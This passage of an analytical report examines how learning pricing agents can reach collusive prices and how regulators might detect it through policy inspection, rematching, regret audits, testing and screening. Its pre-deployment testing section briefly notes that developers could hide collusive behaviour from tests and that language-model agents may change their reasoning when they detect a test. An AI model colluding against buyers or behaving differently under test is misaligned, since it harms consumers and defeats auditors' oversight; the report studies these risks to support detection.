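Harrington therefore proposes to prohibit pricing algorithms that have certain properties. A firm would be liable for using such an algorithm, whether or not it had an agreement with anyone. To find out which properties to ban, he suggests the following research:

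1. Let learning agents set prices in simulated markets until some reach collusive prices and others reach competitive ones.
2. Look for properties that are common in the collusive pricing rules and rare in the competitive ones.
3. Ban those properties in the simulation and check whether prices fall, and whether the agents can still respond efficiently to changes in demand and cost.

The third step matters because banning any response to rivals' prices would stop much collusion but would also stop firms from competing.

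### Objections to liability for an algorithm's properties

The main difficulty is that punishment can look like competition. A firm whose rival cuts its price will often cut its own to keep its customers. The German fuel stations with pricing software matched price cuts quickly, and a rule against such responses could have discouraged price cuts that drivers want. Harrington's comparison of collusive and competitive agents is meant to distinguish punishment from competition, but it will work only if the difference also appears outside the simulated markets. How an investigator could test for that difference depends on the agents' behaviour as well as the law.

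A ban on threats would also miss high prices that arise without threats. Extending the ban to the programs that produce those prices would outlaw some standard learning algorithms and a common way of estimating demand.

Another objection is that managers should not face liability for something they neither intended nor understood. This is persuasive against criminal penalties, but weaker against an order to change the software, or against damages once a firm has had a fair chance to test it, because the firm chose the program and kept the profit. However, the firm could test only the version it had at the time, and an agent that keeps learning may acquire the forbidden property later.

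The gap in the law may be small in practice. Carissimo and Nax, like den Boer and colleagues, argue that agents usually collude only when the firms have arranged to match their settings. If so, an investigator who looked at how the firms set up their software would often find an agreement that Section 1 already covers. That is less likely with language-model agents, which can collude without such an arrangement.

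Nobody has yet shown that independent agents learned to collude in a real market, so a broad ban on pricing algorithms with particular properties would be premature. Requiring firms to keep past versions of their pricing software, and the data it used, would cost much less and let an investigator examine the programs if prices rose.

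## What one agent's policy reveals and what it leaves out

Suppose an investigator has a copy of a firm's pricing program from when prices rose. A Q-learning agent is the easiest kind to inspect because its policy is a table of 225 rows with one price in each. Once the agent stops learning, the table shows what it would charge in every situation it can distinguish. If the investigator cannot tell from this table what prices the market will reach, a more complicated program is unlikely to be more informative.

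### One table and three partners

A smaller table shows the problem. In the market with two possible prices described earlier, each firm earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5, while a firm that undercuts earns 1.25 and leaves its rival with nothing. Agent A remembers the last period's prices and has this policy:

| A's last price | Rival's last price | A's next price |
|---|---|---|
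| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Agent A charges the high price if the previous prices were equal and the low price if they differed. Game theorists call this rule "win-stay, lose-shift", because the agent repeats a price that did well and changes one that did badly. Werner found that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market learned this rule.

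When A competes against a copy of itself, it always ends up charging the high price of 2. If one charges 0.5 while the other charges 2, both charge 0.5 in the next period and return to 2 in the period after that.

If its partner always charges 0.5, A instead alternates between 2 and 0.5 forever. It charges 0.5 after unequal prices, which makes the prices equal, so it then charges 2 and the prices are unequal again.

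The third partner follows the opposite rule, charging 0.5 after equal prices and 2 after unequal ones. If both start at 2, A stays at 2 and the partner drops to 0.5. A then drops to 0.5 while the partner returns to 2, and neither changes its price again.

| A's partner | A's long-run price | Partner's long-run price | A's average profit | Partner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
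| Always charges 0.5 | Alternates between 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Follows the opposite rule | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0 |

Buyers pay 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the other two, although A's table is the same in all three.

A and its copy are tacitly colluding in the strict sense. If one of them undercuts, it gains 0.25 in that period and loses 0.375 in the next, when both charge 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, no plan earns more against A than charging 2 in every period. But the same row that punishes undercutting also makes A alternate when its partner always charges 0.5, so whether that row helps keep prices high depends on the partner.

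A firm using the opposite rule would earn nothing and soon replace its software, so the example proves only that such differences are possible. To test whether these differences also arise between trained agents, researchers have paired those agents with new partners.

### Trained agents with new partners

Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents after training and switched off exploration, but let them keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. When the researchers switched exploration back on, the gain returned to its original level.

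Because these agents kept learning, the recovery reflects both what they learned from their new partners and what they had learned before. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an audit that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published in 2026, separates the two. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market, then froze their policies to stop further learning and exploration. They drew 2,000 random matches between agents from different training runs. The average price index fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with the new ones.

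The two studies' results agree closely, although one measures profits and the other measures prices. If both firms charged the same price, a price index of 0.669 would correspond to a profit gain of about 87%, and an index of 0.134 to about 22%. The conversion is only approximate for the rematched agents, whose prices varied widely.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched agents that had settled on the same price with their old partners, and the index was still only 0.138, so the agents' failure to coordinate wasn't just a disagreement about which price to charge. If both agents' tables give 1.78 as the next price after both firms have charged 1.78, the new pair will stay at that price once it gets there. But the researchers averaged over all 225 starting situations, and most of the other situations must have led to lower prices.

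Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found the same problem with 20 possible prices and a range of production costs. When they gave a frozen agent a new partner with the same costs, average profits fell to about the level of the one-shot equilibrium. In another comparison, two pairs that had settled on the same high price took very different paths back to it after the same forced price cut. An investigator who observed only the settled prices could not have told these pairs apart.

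Agents that keep learning can restore high prices, and in experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues they did so even without exploration. But in simulations by Calvano and colleagues, recovery takes tens of thousands of periods. At one price change an hour, 20,000 periods is more than two years, and by then the policy in use would differ from the one the investigator had read.

### The map of joint strategies

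The two agents' tables together are enough to predict their prices. Each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, because each table gives one price for it. A researcher can draw each situation as a dot, with an arrow to the one that follows. From any dot, the arrows eventually lead to either a single pair of prices that repeats forever or a cycle of several pairs.

Calvano and colleagues drew this map for their trained pairs. In 92% of sessions, every situation led to the pair's long-run prices. They report in their online appendix that reaching those prices took a median of 5 periods, and that in almost 98% of sessions no more than three situations led elsewhere. In the example they describe in detail, prices first moved to a low level that was similar for both firms and then climbed. They interpret the period of low prices as a punishment and the climb as a return to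 cooperation. Prices followed the same pattern if both agents had departed from their usual prices.

The audit produced almost the same map. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), all 225 situations led to a single resting pattern. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw a different conclusion from this. If prices return from every situation, they would return after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is not evidence that the agents recognise a price cut.

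To see how much of this came from training, the researchers filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and ran the forced-deviation test on them. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 70% of the trials, compared with 99% for trained agents. The trained agents also returned faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14, and usually to higher prices. Training therefore had a large effect, but a return to old prices is weak evidence of a reward-punishment scheme because random tables also produce it most of the time.

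An investigator with only one of the two tables cannot draw this map, because the table gives only that firm's next price in each situation. The other firm's price is unknown, which leaves 15 possible next situations. Pairing the same table with a different one can change every arrow, and therefore the pattern that prices settle into.

### Whether low prices are a punishment

Calvano and colleagues' strongest argument that the agents punish price cuts is the overshooting described earlier. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices much further, which they should not do if they were simply drifting back to their resting point.

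Overshooting rules out a smooth return to the resting pattern, but not every mechanical explanation. Each situation has its own row in the Q-table, so the price for one situation need not resemble the price for a neighbouring one. Overshooting shows that the rows just outside the resting pattern lead to low prices, but not how those prices got there.

Early learning may be part of the reason. The agents start with estimates based on a rival that prices at random, and the most profitable price against such a rival is about 1.58. An agent that learned a row mainly while its rival was still exploring heavily could therefore end up with a fairly low price there without having learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the agents rarely visit most situations once exploration fades. Starting values alone cannot be the cause, since random exploration updated each entry about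 20 times in the representative setting. Early learning also doesn't explain why harsher responses went with higher profits across the learning settings.

Price rises provide another test, because a firm that wants to discourage undercutting has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other agent cut its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they do after a price cut.

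Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed price wars after price rises. They also found that agents could settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium and punish departures from them. Agents can therefore punish a price change and return to the earlier price even when that price is bad for both of them.

Epivent and Lambin note that an equilibrium can include low prices in response to a rival's price rise. Both agents' policies may call for low prices after any departure from the usual ones, and this would still deter undercutting. Calvano and colleagues also describe their agents as punishing any move away from the settled prices, although they found that the average response to a rise was milder. Punishing price rises makes the agents look less like a human cartel, but it does not show that a firm would gain by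 undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each trained agent with a grim-trigger program, which starts at a high price but charges low prices permanently after a single undercut. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four periods. A policy that accounted for this retaliation would have kept its price high.

The result weakens the punishment theory less than it seems to, because the frozen agents had never met this program and could not learn from it. The test also started both firms at the same cooperative price, which was an unfamiliar situation for any agent that had settled on other prices during training. Trained agents usually charge low prices in unfamiliar situations. The test shows that the agents have no general rule for dealing with a rival that punishes, but it is weaker evidence about how they deal with the partner they trained with.

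Other partners had a similar effect. Against nine programs with fixed rules, the average price index was 0.155. It was only 0.22 even when the other program always charged the monopoly price. Most of these agents would therefore have looked competitive to an investigator who tested them against simple rivals.

### Whether undercutting would have paid

The forced-deviation test shows whether undercutting is profitable, but only for a price cut that lasts one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that such a cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs.

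A firm that wanted to exploit its rival could also cut its price again during the response, or steer the rival into a situation where the rival charges a high price. The best plan is easy to compute for a Q-learning agent. Once the rival's table is frozen, the agent faces an unchanging environment with 225 situations, and standard methods find the most profitable policy.

In the audit, this best response raised an agent's discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and only one of the 1,024 pairs consisted of two such agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the deviations that would raise their profit.

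Calvano and colleagues had reported much smaller losses. In 50.5% of their representative sessions, both agents played a best response in the situations the pair reached after settling. Across all sessions, the average agent lost only 0.2% by not playing a best response. They concluded that even a very smart opponent would have little room to exploit their agents.

| | Calvano and colleagues | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso |
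|---|---|---|
| One-period price cut unprofitable | More than 95% of cases | 92% of pairs |
| Both agents play a best response | 50.5% of sessions | 1 of 1,024 pairs |
| Average gain available from a best response | 0.2% | 17.5% |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the gap to a difference in what the two studies measured. As they read it, the earlier paper calculated what an agent could gain by changing one price and then following its old policy again. The audit calculated the gain from the best possible plan. An agent that can't gain from any single change may still gain a lot from a sequence of changes.

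This explanation does not fit the earlier paper's definitions. In the online appendix, Calvano and colleagues define the loss as what an agent could earn with a best response to its rival's policy minus what it actually earns. The audit calculated the same quantity. Their starting equation also assumes that the agent chooses the best available price in every later period.

Calvano and colleagues write that they solved "a system of linear equations", and this phrase does support the audit's reading. The equations would be linear if the agent kept following its old policy, but not if it picked the best price in every later period. The calculation may therefore have differed from the definition, or the wording may be loose.

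If the earlier paper did measure single changes, both sets of figures could be right, because small improvements add up when an agent makes one in every period. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 situations, including those that a settled pair never reaches. With a discount factor of 0.95, a plan that improves long-run profit by about 0.9% at every step would gain 17.5% in total.

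Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. In the audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main group for a fixed two million periods and restarted each pair from a random situation every 10,000 periods, while Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs by Calvano and colleagues' rule, the best response still gained 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the losses Calvano and colleagues report had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across sessions, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

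Both teams have published the materials needed to repeat their work, so another researcher could run both calculations on the same tables. If agents in the best-known simulations lose only 0.2%, most pairs are close to an equilibrium in which undercutting does not raise profit, and "tacit collusion" is the right term. If they lose 17.5%, the high prices mostly reflect a failure to optimise, and a firm that discovered the loss would have good reason to change its software. Nobody could calculate the loss from the agent's own table alone, because it depends on how the rival responds.

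### Agents that see only their own price

Some policies do lead to the same prices with new partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents that could see only their own last price, then froze and rematched them as before. Profits with new partners were almost identical to those in training, but they were high only in some cost settings, mainly those with higher costs.

The researchers suggest that firms could make collusion more reliable by coordinating on such a design, even if each firm trained its agent separately. On this view, authorities should look for coordination before the software enters the market, when firms choose what their agents can observe.

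These agents are less sensitive to their rivals because they cannot observe them. Once such an agent stops learning, its last price alone determines its next one, so it goes through the same sequence of prices whoever its rival is. An investigator could predict the agent's long-run price by following its own table from row to row.

The same restriction prevents the agent from retaliating, because it cannot tell when its rival has cut prices. The rival could undercut it indefinitely without any response, so the high prices are not tacit collusion in the strict sense.

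Courthoud (2021) warns in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* against clearing an algorithm just because it ignores competitors' past prices. Agents can learn what he calls self-punishment. After cutting its price once, an agent may follow a policy of keeping it low for several periods, which makes the cut unprofitable even though the rival does nothing. A firm could avoid this loss by changing its own policy, so self-punishment is a weaker deterrent than retaliation. But an agent that learned it could still keep its price high, and checking only whether the algorithm uses rivals' prices would miss it.

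### Why reading one policy is not enough

The case against relying on a single policy can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent that responds to its rival's prices may charge different prices in different situations.
2. The rival's policy helps to determine which situations occur.
3. The market's long-run prices therefore depend on both policies.
4. The same policy can lead to high prices with one plausible partner and to nearly competitive prices with another.
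5. An investigator who has read only one policy therefore cannot tell which prices the market will reach.

The first three steps follow from how the programs work, and the two-price example shows that the outcome can vary. Showing that it varies between plausible partners requires evidence from trained agents, which the rematching experiments provide. The new partners were plausible because they had learned in the same market by the same method, yet the price index still fell by 80%.

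If firms' agents keep learning instead of being frozen, they may reach high prices with almost any partner. The partner's identity would then matter less, which is a fair reason to doubt predictions of competitive prices based on the rematching results. Continued learning wouldn't help an investigator who has only one agent's policy, because that policy would change as the agent adapted to its rival. The investigator would need to know how both agents learn.

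An investigator also cannot reliably predict an agent's prices by assuming a typical partner. Most of the audit's agents priced low with strangers, but guessing that a given agent will price low would be badly wrong if its rival were the partner it had trained with. Nothing in the agent's table identifies that partner.

Agent A's table also can't show on its own why prices are high, because the threat that keeps A from undercutting is in its partner's table. A's table contains only the threat that A makes. It may therefore contain a clear rule for punishing undercutting when prices are low, or no such rule when they are high.

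The table is enough, however, if the agent ignores its rival or charges the same price in every situation. It is also enough if the investigator knows that the rival uses an identical frozen policy, as two clients of one vendor might, because the table then shows how both agents set prices. Two Q-learning agents with identical code do not meet this condition, since each fills in its own table.

### What inspection can show

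An investigator can still get useful evidence from a single policy, starting with its inputs, which are the information that can affect the agent's price. If the price never changes with the rival's past prices, the agent cannot be retaliating directly against those prices. If the program uses nonpublic competitor data, as prosecutors alleged of the rent software, the investigator has found a possible exchange of information without predicting any prices. This may be the most valuable finding from an inspection, because the legal risk from pooled data does not depend on how the rival's policy works.

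An agent's objective is usually in the training code rather than in the finished table. It may be one firm's profit or the joint profit of several competitors. A program that maximises joint profit is strong evidence that its designer wanted prices above the competitive level. An objective limited to one firm's profit does not rule out collusion, since the Q-learning agents in these simulations raised prices together even though each maximised only its own profit.

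Retaliation that a programmer wrote is easy to see when inspecting a policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two such policies by hand as tables. One charged the one-shot equilibrium price for as long as its rival undercut it, and the other switched to that price permanently after a single cut. On a chart of the whole table, both rules appear as clean bands of high and low prices. The tables were the same size as the trained agents' tables, so the trained agents could have represented such a rule.

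The learned tables had no such bands, and their prices looked scattered. The researchers measured the correlation between each agent's response to its rival's last price and the most profitable one-period response. It averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. An inspector looking for a recognisable punishment rule would therefore clear most of these agents, including those that charged high prices with their partners.

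One agent's table also narrows down where prices can settle. Prices can stay constant only if each firm's table has it repeat its last price. Agent A's table does this in two rows, one where both firms last charged 2 and one where A charged 0.5 and its rival charged 2. A and its rival can therefore never settle at 0.5 each, whatever the rival's policy is.

A table with 225 rows leaves more possibilities open. In a table filled in at random, about 15 rows would repeat the agent's last price. The investigator could list the prices in those rows as candidates, but would need the rival's table to find out which ones the two agents can keep charging and which they would reach. The list would also miss price cycles, and more than a third of Calvano and colleagues' representative sessions ended in one.

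Finally, an investigator can calculate which policy would earn a rival the most against the table. If that policy keeps prices high, a rational rival has a reason not to undercut. This is true of agent A, against which a rival would earn the most by charging 2 in every period. A rule like Harrington's proposed ban could use this result, because it describes a property of one program. The calculation doesn't show how A's actual rival behaves, since that rival may have learned a different policy.

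### Neural networks

This inspection is harder when the policy is a neural network, and the investigator still needs the rival's policy as well. The network calculates a price from its inputs through a long series of multiplications and additions, using thousands of numbers or more that were set during training. Even after reading all of these numbers, an investigator would have to run the network to learn what price it would charge in a given situation.

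The number of possible situations is also much larger, because a network can accept any price instead of one of 15 and may take in many past periods, costs and other data. An investigator can run the network on only a sample of these situations, and could miss a retaliation rule that applies only in a narrow range of prices.

Some of the audit's reasoning does not apply to networks that can set any price. Two frozen tables must eventually repeat themselves because they have only 225 situations, but two such networks might never do so. Calculating an exact best response also requires listing every situation. With a network, an investigator would have to search for a profitable plan, and a failed search would not prove that none exists. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that rematching and forced price changes can still be used.

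Networks may also behave differently from tables in situations they have rarely seen. A network uses the same parameters in every situation, so its prices in unfamiliar ones depend partly on what it learned elsewhere. This could make its response to undercutting more consistent than the scattered prices in the tables, or it could spread a mistake to more situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether such agents learn to retaliate.

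Training details also affect prices, and the finished network may not reveal them. Many neural-network agents use experience replay: they store past periods and learn again from samples of them. In *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (2021), agents that sampled their past evenly ended up very close to the one-shot equilibrium price and learned no reward-punishment scheme. Agents whose training favoured recent prices charged more, but less than the agents of Calvano and colleagues. An investigator who wants to know why a network charges high prices should therefore ask for the training code and records as well as the network.

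Better tools for reading networks would help uncover a coded objective, a forbidden input or a rule for retaliation. But even a perfect translation of one agent's network into a table would leave out the rival's policy, just as Agent A's four rows do.

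## Tests that examine behaviour and agents together

An investigator who has read one agent's policy still needs to know how its rivals behave. An authority could collect every firm's policy and run them together, or check how well one firm's prices suited the rivals it faced. It could also test agents with different partners before firms use them, or look for suspicious patterns in market prices. A platform that controls the market can change what agents gain from cutting prices without altering the agents.

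### Querying all the policies together

An auditor who has every firm's frozen policy can draw the map of joint strategies described earlier and see where prices settle. Judging whether those prices are too high normally also requires demand and cost data. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* proposes a way to judge this from the shape of the map alone.

In the three-price version of the market, the map has nine situations. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to both firms charging the one-shot equilibrium price. In a collusive equilibrium, after any departure from the high price, both firms charge the low price before returning to the high one.

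Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with the usual 15 prices and a range of discount factors. They compared the profit gain with the size of the bottleneck, the number of situations that lead directly to the resting pattern, and the average length of the route back. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value, so even the best measure accounts for less than half of the variation in profits. These correlations could help an authority decide which markets to investigate, but they are too weak to show that a particular pair is colluding.

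The method also misses grim triggers. Two firms with this strategy never return to the high price after a price cut, so most of the map leads to the competitive price and looks harmless. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method would class as competitive are grim triggers. An auditor could catch them by also checking whether the firms' current prices lie outside the main part of the map.

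### Measuring regret from one firm's records

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses one firm's records of its prices and sales. These records reflect the rivals' behaviour because the firm's sales depended on what its rivals charged. The auditor does not need the rivals' policies or anyone's source code.

By their definition, a firm is not colluding if its prices are close to a best response to the market it faced. Regret measures how far it fell short. Simple regret compares the firm's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret mentioned earlier, treats each price separately. For all the periods in which the firm charged p, the auditor finds the replacement price q that would have earned the most, and then adds up the gains:

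calibrated regret = sum over all p of [share of periods at p × largest average gain from charging some q instead]

The difference between simple and calibrated regret matters when a firm knows something about its customers. In an example from the paper, buyers value each of two products at anything from 0 to 1, and the firms' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. The one-shot equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Both firms charge 0.66, except that firm 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less and charges them 0.30. No single price would earn firm 1 more than these two prices do, so it has no simple regret. But it would earn about 8% more from the other buyers if it charged them 0.60, and calibrated regret includes this gain.

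The auditor must estimate what the firm would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the firm has to choose its prices partly at random and record the probability of each. The auditor then divides the sales at each price by that price's probability to correct for how often the firm charged it.

Suppose one potential customer arrives in each of 10,000 periods. A firm with no costs charges 1.00 with a probability of 90% and 0.80 with a probability of 10%, and its records show the following:

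| Price | Periods | Units sold | Units sold ÷ probability | Estimated sales per period | Estimated profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 700 | 7,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

In the periods when the firm charged 1.00, it would have earned 0.16 more on average by charging 0.80. It charged 1.00 in 90% of periods, so this adds 0.144 to its regret. When it charged 0.80, switching to 1.00 would have lost money, so those periods add nothing. The firm's calibrated regret is 0.144 per period, about a third of its actual profit.

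The auditor adds a margin for statistical error and compares the total with twice a tolerated level of regret, r. If r is 0.05, the limit is 0.10 and the firm fails.

### How much data an audit needs

Hartline, Long and Zhang prove that the audit is reliable after this many periods:

periods = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of a wrong result, and m is the lowest probability with which the firm charges any price. In the example, k = 2, the highest price is 1, r = 0.05 and m = 0.1. With α = 0.05, the audit needs about 2 million periods, or nearly four years at one price a minute. After only 10,000 periods, the margin for error would be about 0.70, so even a perfectly competitive firm would fail. With ten prices, each charged at least 2% of the time, the audit needs about 1.7 billion periods.

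The formula guarantees reliability under very general conditions, so a real audit might need less data than it requires. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge that the data requirement is large and think the audit best suits online markets with very frequent sales. A landlord who signs a few leases a week could not produce enough data.

Random pricing is also costly. A firm might have to pick its price at random in a fifth of all periods to charge each of ten prices at least 2% of the time. The 2025 paper removes the requirement to try every price, but its auditor makes pessimistic assumptions about the untried ones. The auditor assumes that the firm would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it tried, or to every customer if it never tried a lower price. A firm that always charges 1.00 therefore cannot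 pass merely by never trying 0.80. The same rule would catch firms that overestimate the best price and then stop experimenting.

### What passing and failing mean

A firm that fails the test has either priced too far from its best response or not shown that it priced well. It may have colluded, made an honest mistake or collected too little data. Hartline and his co-authors see little harm in a test that fails firms for pricing badly, because good algorithms are readily available and no profit-seeking firm has a reason to use a poor one. That standard is reasonable for a large online seller, but a small firm may not have enough data to meet it.

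Passing means the firm's prices were close to a best response for some plausible cost. The auditor may not know the true cost, so the method uses whichever cost in an agreed range gives the lowest regret. In the worked example, a firm with a unit cost of 0.55 would earn more by charging 1.00 (0.180 per period) than by charging 0.80 (0.175). If the auditor's range went up to 0.55 and the firm had enough data, it would pass even though its true cost is zero.

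Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning agents that had no memory of past prices. The agents mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65 in the market where the equilibrium prices are 0.50 and 0.55. At the first firm's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the firm passed. An auditor therefore needs independent evidence of costs. Vendors could help by recording the costs their clients enter into the software.

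The result also covers only the period the auditor examined. A firm that chose at random between a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if it ran the competitive one during that period.

### High prices despite low regret

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a learner with no calibrated regret can end up in a market with near-monopoly prices if its rival sets prices in the right way. An authority that audited only the learner would find nothing wrong.

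Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would fail the audit. In the version of that market with continuous prices, the learner charges just under 1 and the rival earns 0.37 per period. Against those prices, the rival could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its regret is about 0.6. The audit therefore has to cover every seller. If all of them have vanishing calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, which is like a one-shot equilibrium except that firms may respond to related information, such as the day of the week.

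The 2025 paper constructs a market in which both sellers have no simple regret yet charge and earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, so simple regret would not be enough for this reply.

The reply is convincing but depends on a strict standard. The calculation holds the learner's prices fixed, although the learner would have cut its price if its rival had kept undercutting it, so the rival may have lost nothing in the long run by charging high prices. Two agents that avoid undercutting each other because they expect retaliation would also fail the test, even though neither could gain from a price cut. The test therefore lets an auditor detect harmful pricing without deciding whether threats or mistakes caused it, but it would require firms to price as if their rivals would never react, and US law currently allows firms to take those reactions into account.

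*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, classes both a seller that deliberately leads prices upwards and one that charges too much out of ignorance as non-competitive, because the two look the same in the data. It does not call either collusive.

The audit's designers prefer auditing to banning every form of implicit communication between algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in some games, agents that learn well cannot avoid generating information that helps them predict each other. They suggest legally protecting algorithms that pass tests on real data, and scrutinising shared vendors and pooled confidential data more closely. Their proof uses specially constructed games, so it is a good argument against a blanket ban but does not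 show how often the problem arises in ordinary markets.

### Testing agents before firms use them

A regret audit can begin only after customers have paid the prices. Testing an agent in a simulated market could reveal a problem earlier. The tester needs a working copy of the program and a model of demand and costs. If the agent will keep learning, the tester also needs its learning procedure.

The result depends heavily on the choice of partners, and the rematching experiments showed that strangers and simple rivals are not enough. A better set would include:

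- a copy of the agent, because competing firms may buy the same product;
- an agent that trained alongside it, to find any coordination they learned together;
- agents that trained separately by the same method;
- the products that rival firms already use;
- a program that searches for the most profitable response to the agent.

The tester should run these matches with learning switched off and again with it on, because agents that kept learning restored high prices with new partners. The number of matches grows quickly with group size. Ten products can form 55 different pairs and 715 different groups of four, if a product can be matched with copies of itself. Each group needs many runs because chance affects the outcome. Testing only some of the groups is risky, since profits in Lee's markets with four language-model agents varied widely from one mix to another.

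The simulated market may also be misleading. The Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues had a much smaller profit gain when one firm entered and left at random. An agent could therefore fail a collusion test in a simple simulation and still compete in a more complicated real market. It could also pass the test and then collude in the real market, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the situations that a program may meet. Hartline and colleagues add that a developer could hide collusive behaviour from the test, and compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Lee and Park warn that language-model agents may adapt their reasoning once they detect a test.

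A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If prices rise in the simulation, the tester can repeat the run, force a price cut and look for the cause. Passing shows only that prices stayed low with the partners and market tested. An authority could publish a fixed set of tests so that firms know what to expect, but developers could then tune their agents to pass them. Keeping some of the test partners secret would make such tuning harder.

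### Screening market prices

Screening requires the least access. An authority searches existing price records for patterns that are unusual under competition, such as prices that stay above an estimated competitive level or margins that are higher in markets with fewer firms. A screen can also detect sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as those at German fuel stations.

As with the fuel stations, an authority cannot tell from price records alone why prices are high. Two firms that both charge 1.78 for a year may be deterring each other from undercutting, misjudging demand in the same way or following one vendor's advice. Their costs may also be higher than the authority thinks. Lee and Park note that even a clear anomaly in market prices may be impossible to attribute to any one agent.

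Screens also raise false alarms. Suppose that firms collude in 20 of 1,000 local markets, and that a screen catches all 20 but also flags 5% of the others. It flags 69 markets, 49 of which have no collusion. An authority can use screening to decide where to demand policies and internal records, but not as a substitute for them.

Some coordination does not show up in any single firm's prices. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, demonstrate this for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the seller receives two thirds on average. If they always make the same random bid, the seller receives only half on average, but each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so no amount of data on one bidder would reveal the difference. A regret audit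 might also miss it if the auditor has to tolerate as much random variation as honest bidders show.

Comparing bidders can reveal this coordination, but honest bidders' behaviour is also correlated. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which firms compete to assemble blocks of transactions. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen could flag only pairs whose correlation exceeded a threshold, which they estimated at between 0.50 and 0.81. More data would not lower this threshold. In a separate experiment with language-model bidders, two agents built on the same model had a correlation of only about 0.05 after the researchers accounted for public information, and agents built on different models had almost none.

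They conclude that authorities should count a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove coordination from bids. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and grouping the identities by operator more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration. For pricing software, this would mean recording which firms use which vendor or model, much like the census that Clark and Ershov recommend for fuel stations.

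### Rewarding price cuts

An online marketplace can influence prices without inspecting any algorithm, because it decides which products customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that show a seller's product to more customers when the seller cuts its price.

A simple platform rule may not be enough to prevent collusion in the standard two-firm market. Suppose the platform shows only the cheaper product, and picks one at random if the prices are equal. The firms then maximise their joint profit by both charging about 1.80, which gives each an average profit of 0.276. A firm that undercuts slightly gets all the customers and earns about 0.552 for one period. If both firms then cut their prices to cost forever, holding the high price is worthwhile for any discount factor of at least 0.5. The threshold without the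 rule is 0.39, so the rule makes collusion harder, but agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could still sustain it.

A platform could go further by letting a firm that cuts its price keep the extra customers for longer, even if its rival soon matches the cut. The rival would then have to charge much less to retaliate. Johnson and colleagues prove that the kind of rules they study can greatly benefit buyers even when sellers are infinitely patient and try to collude. In their simulations with pricing algorithms, these gains sometimes required rules that took past behaviour into account and treated sellers unequally. These rules led to low prices by making it harder for the algorithms to take turns serving customers and share the profits.

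Under such rules, customers may see fewer products, and a seller may lose exposure because of what it charged months ago. A platform that earns a commission on each sale may prefer higher prices. The rules work only where someone controls what buyers see, so they would not work for fuel stations on a public road.

### Pricing as an example of multi-agent risk

AI safety researchers cite algorithmic pricing as a case in which agents together cause harm that testing each one separately could miss. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort such failures into three groups: miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation. They cite the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, in which the agents could not send messages.

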